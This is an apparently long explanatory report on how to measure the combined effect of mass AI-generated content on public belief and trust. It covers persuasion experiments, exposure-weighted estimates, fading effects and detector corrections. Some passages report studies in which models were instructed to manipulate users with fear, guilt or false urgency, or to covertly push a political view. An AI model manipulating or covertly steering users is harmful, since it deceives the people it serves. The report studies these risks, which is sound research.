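# Measuring the combined effect of high-volume AI content on what people know and trust

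## What persuasion tests measure and what they leave out

Generative AI systems can produce an article, a product review or a reply to a stranger quickly and cheaply. Researchers worried about the effect on public knowledge have mostly studied this content one item at a time. They have someone read a message or talk with a chatbot, then record how far that person's opinion moves. The average movement among people who receive the content is its *per-message persuasiveness*. The wider notion of *aggregate epistemic harm* is the total damage that a body of content does to a population's ability to form accurate, well-founded beliefs.

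Persuasion is one way AI content can do that damage, and sheer volume may be another. With enough content, people may become unsure what is true, stop trusting sources that deserve trust, or give up checking, even if no single item convinces them. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, and some expect AI to do public knowledge more good than harm. Persuasion tests are still the place to start because they are the best-developed measurement in the field and provide most of the evidence on AI's influence.

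### The standard test

Researchers recruit participants, usually through an online survey platform, and ask them to rate how strongly they hold a belief, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign participants to two groups. One group reads a message or has a conversation meant to shift that belief, while the control group spends about as long on something else. Everyone then rates the belief again, and the researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, usually adjusting for each person's first rating.

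Persuasion tests need a control group because people change their answers for many reasons, such as thinking harder the second time or guessing what the researchers want to hear. Suppose agreement rises by 9 points among people who talked with a chatbot and by 2 points in the control group. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, it's reasonable to attribute the 7-point difference to the chatbot.

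Two studies can both report "the effect of AI" but measure quite different things, depending on what their control groups do. If the control group chats about something neutral, the study measures the effect of persuasion compared with no persuasion. If the group reads a one-sided leaflet, the study measures only how much more persuasive the chatbot is than the leaflet.

### Judging arguments from a forum

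An early industry test had no before-and-after measurement. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, a document on risks and test results released with the model in early 2025, includes an evaluation built on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members. Users there post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A user whose mind changes awards a "delta" to the successful reply.

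OpenAI collected posts from the forum along with persuasive replies that people had written, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters scored the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one. Replies from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini would do so roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It saw no clear superhuman performance, a term it reserved for scores far above the 95th percentile.

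The raters judged replies to opinions that other people had posted, and nobody recorded whether reading a reply changed anyone's view. A reply can impress an onlooker and still fail to persuade the person who holds the opinion. Percentiles also don't measure changes in belief, so the 85th percentile might correspond to a large or a trivial difference in how many people change their minds. The result still mattered because OpenAI rated o3-mini "medium" for persuasion, and its rules at the time allowed it to release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

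### Manipulation in three domains

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Google DeepMind paper, follows the standard design and adds to it. It reports nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, and distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which offers evidence the person can weigh.

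The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their support for a policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third, the control group, then turned over cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

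This design let the team separate *propensity*, how often a model tries to manipulate, from *efficacy*, how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. To measure propensity, the team had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8 percent without it.

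Explicitly steering the model to manipulate people mostly didn't make it more effective. On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of the four outcomes, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, explicit steering worked better on one outcome. In health, the version without explicit steering did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups or making people doubt their surroundings was associated with more. These correlations don't establish that any tactic caused the difference, but they are a reason not to treat a count of manipulative messages as a measure of damage.

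Doubt about one's surroundings is close to the kind of harm that a large volume of AI content might do, but in this analysis it is treated only as a way to change people's views on a policy. The belief and behaviour measures weren't designed to detect whether participants went on to trust other sources less.

Akbulut and colleagues study interactions between one person and one model. They acknowledge that their work only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies and excludes the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns. They raise the possibility that small harms to individuals add up to a large harm to society. Generalising from their results is also risky, because participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. King (2026) adds in DeepMind's own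 summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June 2026, used the standard test to compare AI systems with human persuaders. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy positions and then exchanged text messages with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

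AI beat every group of strong human persuaders it faced. These included roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points on a 100-point scale | AI's lead over them, in points |
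|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems probably led because they could write more text, faster. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but this did not improve their results significantly. They then limited the AI to human speed and length, and the gap between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points. Under these limits, the AI also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

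Across the 13 conditions that the researchers compared, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was wrong (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). So quantity matters even within a single conversation. The researchers note that people might come away better informed, depending on how accurate the AI is and what other advocacy it displaces, but they also raise the concern that people can't absorb so much so fast.

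In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from a conversation with a canvasser.

The effects had mostly faded when the team followed up with participants in September 2026. Among those who re-rated their policy views, a median of ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. Because the effects fade this much, it matters how often people have such conversations. Another 2026 experiment examined this by running covert persuasion over eight weeks.

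Hackenburg and colleagues also point out a limit on what their headline result can support. *Exposure*, meaning how many people see a piece of content or how often they see it, varies far more from item to item than persuasiveness does, so it can matter more for influence on a mass audience. A persuasion test holds exposure fixed, because the experimenter shows the content to every participant and pays them to stay. It is hard to get 14 minutes of somebody's attention outside a paid survey.

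### OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework

AI companies have not agreed on whether persuasion is a danger they should test for before releasing a model. OpenAI treated it as one until April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on preparing for severe risks from its most capable models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for risks that meet five conditions. The risk must have a plausible path to severe harm, and the capability behind it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and that many of the problems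 need society-wide solutions. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists what it would rely on instead: written rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, gathered reactions to OpenAI's downgrade of persuasion risk. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that the decision ignores context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern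 in which companies lower the priority of a risk just as their systems approach it. But an anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle the matter through terms of service, arguing that persuasion risk is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical or biological attack.

His argument about timing is good, especially when the concern is volume. A test run before release can't observe how much content people will produce with a model or how many others will see it, because there is no audience yet. The criteria are harder to defend as a guide to how much harm there is. A harm that builds up slowly, a little per person across a large population, is likely to fail a requirement of immediacy or a threshold in deaths and dollars, however large it eventually becomes. Its absence from the framework is therefore weak evidence that it's small.

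King reports that DeepMind, by contrast, has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, but this threshold also concerns changes in a person's beliefs and behaviour during direct interactions with an AI.

### The firehose of falsehood

Propagandists used volume as a tactic well before language models could write for them. The best-known account is *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It describes how Russian propaganda had changed since the country's 2008 incursion into Georgia, and by 2016 ran through many channels at high volume with no regard for the truth.

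RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), a write-up of a talk by Christopher Paul, describes four features of the model. Propagandists put out a large volume of material through many outlets, they do so quickly and continuously, they have no commitment to reality, and they have no commitment to consistency. The last feature is unusual because persuaders normally want a coherent story. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 came down over Ukraine, propagandists spread many competing explanations and accusations, partly to distract people and partly to find out which rumours would catch on.

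Paul made two claims about why this works. The first is that people find a claim easier to believe when they hear it often, especially from someone like themselves. The standard test could in principle check that. The second is that if most of what people come across deserves suspicion, they will tend to discount the few trustworthy sources as well. In that case, the propagandist gains even if the audience rejects every story. RAND's write-up offers this as an explanation of the tactic but doesn't measure the tactic's effect on any audience, and Paul was unsure what Russia hoped to achieve by meddling in the 2016 American election.

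*Flooding* means producing so much content that the volume itself has effects, whether or not any single item is convincing. A persuasion test that examines one item at a time can miss these effects. Suppose a reader thinks it 80 percent likely that investigators are right about the cause of a plane crash. Propagandists then circulate five other explanations, each incompatible with the rest, and each gains 4 percentage points of the reader's belief. A researcher who tests any one of these stories will record a shift of 4 points and may well call it minor, but the five together have lowered the reader's belief in the investigators' account by 20 points, to 60 percent.

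In 2016, a firehose propaganda campaign needed what RAND's write-up calls armies of paid trolls. AI can now do much of the trolls' writing, which makes this old tactic relevant to the study of AI.

### From production to effect

Several steps separate the writing of a text from any damage to public knowledge, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one step for evidence about another. Fake text messages about parcels are a convenient example because most people with a phone have received one.

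*Production* is how many such texts scammers send. *Exposure* is how many get through the phone companies' filters and are seen. *Individual response* is what the people who see them believe and do, including how they treat the next message. The *effect on the whole system* is what follows when many people respond at once. For example, customers may stop reading couriers' genuine notices, and couriers may then have to find another way to reach them.

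A persuasion test measures how individuals respond to a message, and usually only whether they believe the message's own claim. Producing more content doesn't affect readers if nobody sees it, though for institutions that have to read whatever arrives, more production almost automatically means more exposure. Adding up individual responses doesn't always give the effect on the system either, because people react to one another and organisations adapt. Evidence is thinnest on these system-level effects. Of 86 papers in a review by the Carnegie Endowment, only nine claimed to measure impact.

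Hardly anyone believes the twentieth parcel scam text of the year, so a before-and-after test of the belief "a parcel is waiting for me" would show almost no effect. A scammer would call that text a failure. But the twenty texts together may still have done more than one kind of harm.

*Confusion* means lower discernment, or more uncertainty about a question on which good evidence exists. *Discernment* is how well a person tells true items from false ones, regardless of how readily they believe things in general. A customer who can no longer tell the courier's real notice from the fake ones has lost discernment. If the customer has instead started deleting everything, only their *response bias*, a general tendency to accept or to reject, may have changed, and they might still sort real from fake well if they looked.

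*Distrust* means being less willing to believe a source or a kind of evidence. It isn't harmful in itself, and being wary of texts from unknown numbers is sensible. It is harmful when people distrust reliable sources without good reason, as when a customer ignores a true warning from their bank.

*Attention exhaustion* is the loss of time or willingness to seek, read and check information because there is too much of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an extreme form, "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people stop looking for the truth as it gets harder to tell from falsehood. The same paper predicts that fact-checking and peer review will also struggle, because their speed and capacity are limited and those of AI generation are not. Both are arguments about what could happen and need measurements to support them.

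### Which mechanisms depend on volume

Catalogues of AI risk differ in how much space they give to the effects of AI content on what people know and trust. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places influence and manipulation under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and criminal content. That category suits cases where someone aims AI at a target better than cases where millions of people publish machine-written text for ordinary reasons and any harm comes from the combined volume.

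In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) examine a closely related concern, society's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. They highlight three ways AI can weaken that capacity. AI can persuade and manipulate people. It can encourage *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over their thinking to a machine and may lose the skill. And it can create *feedback loops*, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output, narrowing the range of ideas available to both. They also think AI could improve public knowledge to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

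Feedback loops depend most directly on the volume of AI content, because the narrowing should get worse as machine-made material becomes a larger share of what people and models draw on. Persuasion depends on volume through exposure, since an effect of a given size matters more when it reaches more people. Cognitive offloading depends on volume least. It depends on how much a person relies on AI, and someone could lose the habit of thinking problems through even with very little AI content in circulation.

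None of the three is flooding itself. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) comes closer, listing an "epistemic flood" as a separate threat. It also draws attention to the institutions that receive public input. When AI changes how easy it is to take part in public life, these institutions may process that input less faithfully, even if no official changes their mind about anything.

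## Adding up persuasion across a population

A persuasion test gives the average effect of one message on a person who receives it. The simplest way to get from there to a whole population is to multiply that effect by the number of times people see the message, do the same for every other message, and add up the results:

*total effect = the sum, over all items, of exposure × effect per exposure*

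Suppose 1,000 people read an article that lowers their trust in the local hospital by 3 points on a 100-point scale, while 100,000 people see a headline that lowers it by 0.2 points. The article contributes 3,000 points of lost trust and the headline 20,000. Together they lower average trust by 0.115 points in a town of 200,000 people. A persuasion test would find that the article has fifteen times the headline's effect per reader, although the headline caused most of the total loss.

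The formula multiplies the effect per exposure, which comes from experiments, by the amount of exposure, which comes from records of what people actually saw. This is only safe if a tenth exposure has about as much effect as a first and the effects last long enough to matter, and both assumptions are doubtful.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this reasoning to real data to estimate how much links on Facebook had put Americans off COVID-19 vaccines between January and March 2021, the first three months of the rollout. They could not test every link in an experiment, so they worked in stages, as described in *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a press release from MIT Sloan, the business school where Allen and Rand worked.

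The researchers began with randomised experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be misinformation, and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the same headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The one quality that reliably predicted how much a headline reduced people's intention to get vaccinated was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in those months, and combined each prediction with Facebook's figures for how many users had viewed the link.

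Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did the most harm per view. False claims, such as that the vaccines contained microchips, lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, according to *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* (2024), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. But flagged links drew only 8.7 million views, or 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. Averaged over Facebook's 233 million American users, they lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 points. Vaccine-sceptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged, many of them from respected newspapers, lowered intentions by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

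Dividing 8.7 million views by 233 million users gives 0.037 views per user, and multiplying that by 1.5 points gives 0.056, close to the smaller published figure of 0.05. Each view of an unflagged story had a smaller effect, so the formula also implies that these stories had more than 46 times as many views as the flagged ones, or over 400 million.

One *Chicago Tribune* story drew 54.9 million of those views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Its headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article.

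The 46-fold ratio is easier to trust than either of the totals behind it. Survey participants read the headlines a researcher puts in front of them, whereas Facebook users scroll past much of what counts as "viewed". This probably inflates both totals much more than the ratio. The experiments also measured intentions, which people don't always act on. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen said that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated if they hadn't seen the unflagged stories, but she called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

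This result suggests that counting false articles could miss much of the harm from AI content. In this case, stories that fact-checkers had no reason to flag did most of the harm because so many people saw them.

### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* generalizes this point. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than an average one. A message's total impact is its reach multiplied by its persuasiveness, and reach varies far more, so an average message with a huge audience will generally have more impact than a highly persuasive one with an average audience.

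Figures from two of the studies described above fit this pattern. The *Tribune* story had nearly 270 times as many views as the average link in the Facebook data, which had about 204,000. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, the AI systems were less than three times as persuasive as ordinary survey workers.

This doesn't settle what a propagandist should spend money on. Exposure varies enormously between items, but most people who try to make something go viral fail. A campaign that has already paid for an audience might find it easier to improve its message with AI than to find a second audience of the same size.

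Flooding is a way to get exposure without any single item becoming popular. A propagandist could publish 10,000 items that 500 people each see, for 5 million views. AI makes the items cheap to produce, but together they would get less than a tenth of the views that the *Tribune* story did. They would also compete with one another for the same readers' time.

### What it costs to be heard

Political scientists often follow John Zaller (1992) in splitting persuasion into two steps. A person has to *receive* a message before they can *accept* it. Persuasion tests ensure the first step by paying people for their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the cost of both steps.

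They started with the second step, comparing chatbots with videos that argued for the same policies. Two experiments with 10,417 participants found them about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges by about 13 percentage points. About a month later, the increase had fallen to about 5 points, and they used this lasting effect to calculate costs.

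Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to guess how much of the videos' effect in the survey would remain if the videos ran as unskippable YouTube ads. The guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. They used the lowest, reasoning that real campaigns often achieve very little and that experts tend to be overconfident. One percent of 5 points is 0.05 points, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 people who see the ad. Showing it to 2,000 people at 5 cents each costs $100.

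The researchers measured the cost of recruiting people to talk to the chatbots. They ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, ran other ads offering $1 for a chat, and priced the same conversation on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
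| Chatbot, through an unpaid invitation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with $1 offered | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots come out cheaper than ads only because the researchers treated the two methods differently. They cut the ad's effect to 1 percent of what it was in the survey but left the chatbot's effect unchanged, which they acknowledge could favor the chatbot. If the ad keeps 14 percent of its effect, the experts' median guess, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also keeps only 14 percent, its cost rises to between $340 and $530. The chatbot may deserve a smaller discount, since someone who chooses to chat is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. But the two discounts would have to be very different to offset a cost per persuaded voter that is about 50 to 75 times higher.

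The number of people willing to talk to a chatbot also limits how many it can persuade. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 typed at least two statements to the chatbot.

Chatbots have since become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison in August 2025 with four newer models. On the same tuition policy, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. If the lasting effect has also grown by half, the cost per persuaded voter falls by a third, for example from $74 to $49. Getting people to talk to a political chatbot is still as difficult as before. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good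 persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives this as a main reason for doubting that AI persuasion will matter as much as some people claim, because he thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot could secretly instruct it to favour one side of an issue whenever existing users raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice input and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

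Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. The control group used an ordinary chatbot. The "stealth" group used one with a hidden instruction to argue, whenever it could do so naturally, against the participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

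The researchers chose basic income as a favorable topic for the covert chatbot, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. Even so, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story to everybody's digest and put suggested economic questions on the home page. That brought the figure to 60 percent by the end, when the chatbot had raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations.

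The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of people's answers. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

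Lack of exposure explains part of this gap. If the covert chatbot had no effect on the 40 percent who never encountered the topic, the average effect came entirely from the other 60 percent, whose average effect was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. Velez and colleagues' own estimate is a little higher, at 0.068 SD. They divided by 0.51 because the hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. By either estimate, a covert chatbot that reached everyone would still have had only about a sixth to a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

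The two models behind the service, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were capable of larger effects. In a separate survey experiment, they shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD when they argued openly. The covert version said much less about the topic, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open version. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14 SD. That is still well below 0.36 SD, and people who talked about money that day may have differed from the rest.

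More persuasion didn't produce more change in participants' views, and the weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up. Earlier conversations suggested that some participants would give the chatbot many more openings to persuade them than others would. The third of participants expected to give the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third expected to give the fewest, but their views moved no further.

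Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger and that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect. But the tenfold gap is misleading for a population, because the 0.034 is an average over everybody in the stealth group, including those the chatbot never reached, while the 0.36 applies only to people who complete a conversation. An open campaign would need about 9 percent of the population to complete one to match the covert effect. Only 0.9 percent of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' Meta ad typed two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 SD on the people who talk averages out to about 0.003 SD across everybody who sees the ad, a tenth of what covert persuasion achieved. The comparison favours the covert chatbot, because the researchers paid people to use it and steered them towards economics. But a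 company with hundreds of millions of users already has the audience that a campaign would have to buy.

Customers' reactions might hold such a company back. The stealth group was somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company that pushed harder might persuade more people but also lose more customers.

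Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, it should be visible in the world by now, and that there is no evidence of it. This is a good argument against effects as large as those in survey experiments, but a weaker one against effects of the size that Velez and colleagues found. Even in their experiment, with random assignment and 2,566 people in the final comparison, the 1-point shift in votes was too small to distinguish from zero. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but nobody would notice it by watching the election.

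### Fading and repetition

Adding up exposures is accurate only if each one has its full effect and that effect lasts. How long the effects last varies a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' first chatbot experiment, from 2025, the effect was 0.363 points on a five-point scale immediately afterward and 0.206 points five weeks later, so a little over half remained. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, only about 15 percent of the AI systems' effect remained after ten months.

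In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) measured how long the effects of partisan news last. People who read a short Fox News article against legalising marijuana became more conservative on the issue, and the effect was still there about two weeks later. An MSNBC article in favour had no clear effect at any point. In another experiment, people who watched an MSNBC clip about breaking up big technology companies wanted to break up 0.49 more companies than people who had watched a cookery clip. After a week, the difference had fallen to 0.23, and the effect of a Fox News article on the same subject had nearly disappeared.

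The total effect of repeated messages depends heavily on how fast each effect fades. Suppose people receive a new message every week, each message moves them by 1 point, and half of any effect fades each week. The total effect is 1 point after the first message, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it never goes above 2. In general, if a share *r* of the effect survives each week, the total levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times the effect of a single message. The chatbot effect that fell from 0.363 to 0.206 in five weeks lost about 11 percent a week, if it faded at a steady rate. At that rate, the total effect of weekly conversations with the chatbot would level off at roughly nine times the effect of one.

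That calculation still gives every message the same effect as the first. Baum and colleagues tried to test this by giving some people one partisan article and others two, a week apart. They found no reliable evidence that two articles had more effect than one, but their estimates were very imprecise. Two Fox News articles could have had anywhere from about −5 to +6 times the effect of one. They calculated that a conclusive experiment with the same design would need 33,083 people, and a simpler version 11,028, if the second article had as much effect as the first. Both numbers would be higher if it had less, which they think is likely.

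Earlier experiments point towards diminishing returns. In one, a second partisan editorial had a further effect, but a smaller one than the first. In another, repetition added nothing. Velez and colleagues' result fits with these, but each person got only two or three covert mentions over eight weeks, so it isn't much of a test of heavy repetition.

Repeating a message can also reduce some people's support for it. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. With repetition, people who were well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to understand and became more supportive of climate action, while people who were hostile to scientific authority found them harder to follow and more tiring to read, and became less supportive. Because the effects ran in opposite directions, a single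 number for "effect per exposure" would be wrong for both groups.

Repetition reliably makes a statement easier to believe, as Paul argued in his account of Russian propaganda. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*, and it can occur even when people know enough to reject the statement. Most persuasion tests measure something different, which is whether people change their opinion on an issue. Someone might find the claim "basic income makes people stop working" more familiar and therefore more believable the fifth time without changing their mind about basic income. The effect helps propagandists who repeat one claim through many outlets, but it should help less when they put out a different story every day.

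If repeated views have diminishing effects, the Facebook totals are too high. Dividing 2.7 billion views by 233 million users gives an average of nearly 12 views of vaccine links per user in three months, and the formula assumes the twelfth has the same effect as the first. The 46-fold ratio would also shrink somewhat, because people were far more likely to see several unflagged stories than several flagged ones. Only very steep diminishing returns would reverse the ranking.

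### When opposite effects cancel

When effects point in opposite directions, the formula subtracts one from the other. Velez and colleagues faced this problem because their open chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. It moved opponents by 0.22 SD and supporters by 0.42 SD, and the researchers counted both as positive because each group moved towards the side the chatbot was arguing. If they had instead recorded the change in support for basic income, the two movements would have offset each other. In a population with two opponents for every supporter, the average change in support would have been less than 0.01 SD, and the chatbot would have appeared to have almost no effect even though it moved both groups.

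In that example, each person moves in only one direction, so a researcher can see what happened by looking at the two camps separately. But opposing effects can also cancel out within one person. Suppose a water company has tested a town's taps properly and found too much lead in 10 percent of them. A resident who has read the results estimates the figure at 10 percent and is confident that it is between 8 and 12. She then comes across dozens of posts, half claiming that the company exaggerated the problem to justify higher bills and half claiming that it hid the worst results. The first group lowers her estimate by 3 points and the second raises it by 3, so her best guess is still 10 percent and the formula gives a total effect of zero. But she now thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percent, and she no longer knows whether to buy a filter.

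Existing research on competing messages covers only part of what happens in such cases. A 2010 paper by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, which Baum and colleagues review, suggests that contradictory arguments can cancel each other's effect on opinions, as the formula predicts. But a measure of average opinion can't show whether people also became less certain. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask the resident for her range as well as her best guess, or check whether she can still tell the company's real test results from the invented ones.

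## Counting AI-generated content and the people who see it

The estimate of how vaccine stories affected Americans' intentions to get vaccinated depended on Facebook's record of how often users had viewed each link. Researchers rarely have such a record for AI-generated content. They can more easily count how much of it exists, but they must do so carefully because most AI text is unlabeled.

### How researchers estimate the share

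Researchers draw a sample from a list of items called a *sampling frame*. They run the sample through a *detector*, a program that tries to tell machine-written text from human writing. Then they correct the result for the detector's mistakes.

The sampling frame determines which content an estimate describes. Samples of forum comments, newspaper articles and new websites could each produce a figure for "the share of AI content online", and there's no reason to expect the three figures to agree.

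Detectors make two kinds of mistake: they miss some AI text, and they flag some human text. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags overall is a mixture of correct hits and false alarms:

*observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)*

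Rearranging this gives the correction:

*true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a detector with a tested sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98 flags 35 percent of 2,000 web pages. The true share of AI pages is then (0.35 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 37.5 percent. That is 750 AI pages and 1,250 human ones. The detector correctly flags 675 of the AI pages and wrongly flags 25 of the human ones, for a total of 700, or 35 percent. If its specificity is only 0.90, the same 35 percent implies a true share of (0.35 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or about 31 percent.

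Specificity matters most when AI text is rare. If a detector with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5 percent of a sample, the corrected share of AI text is zero, because the detector would flag that many pages even if people had written them all. The correction also assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on the sample as in testing, which is doubtful if the tests used raw chatbot output and the sample is full of text that people have edited or translated.

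### A third of new websites

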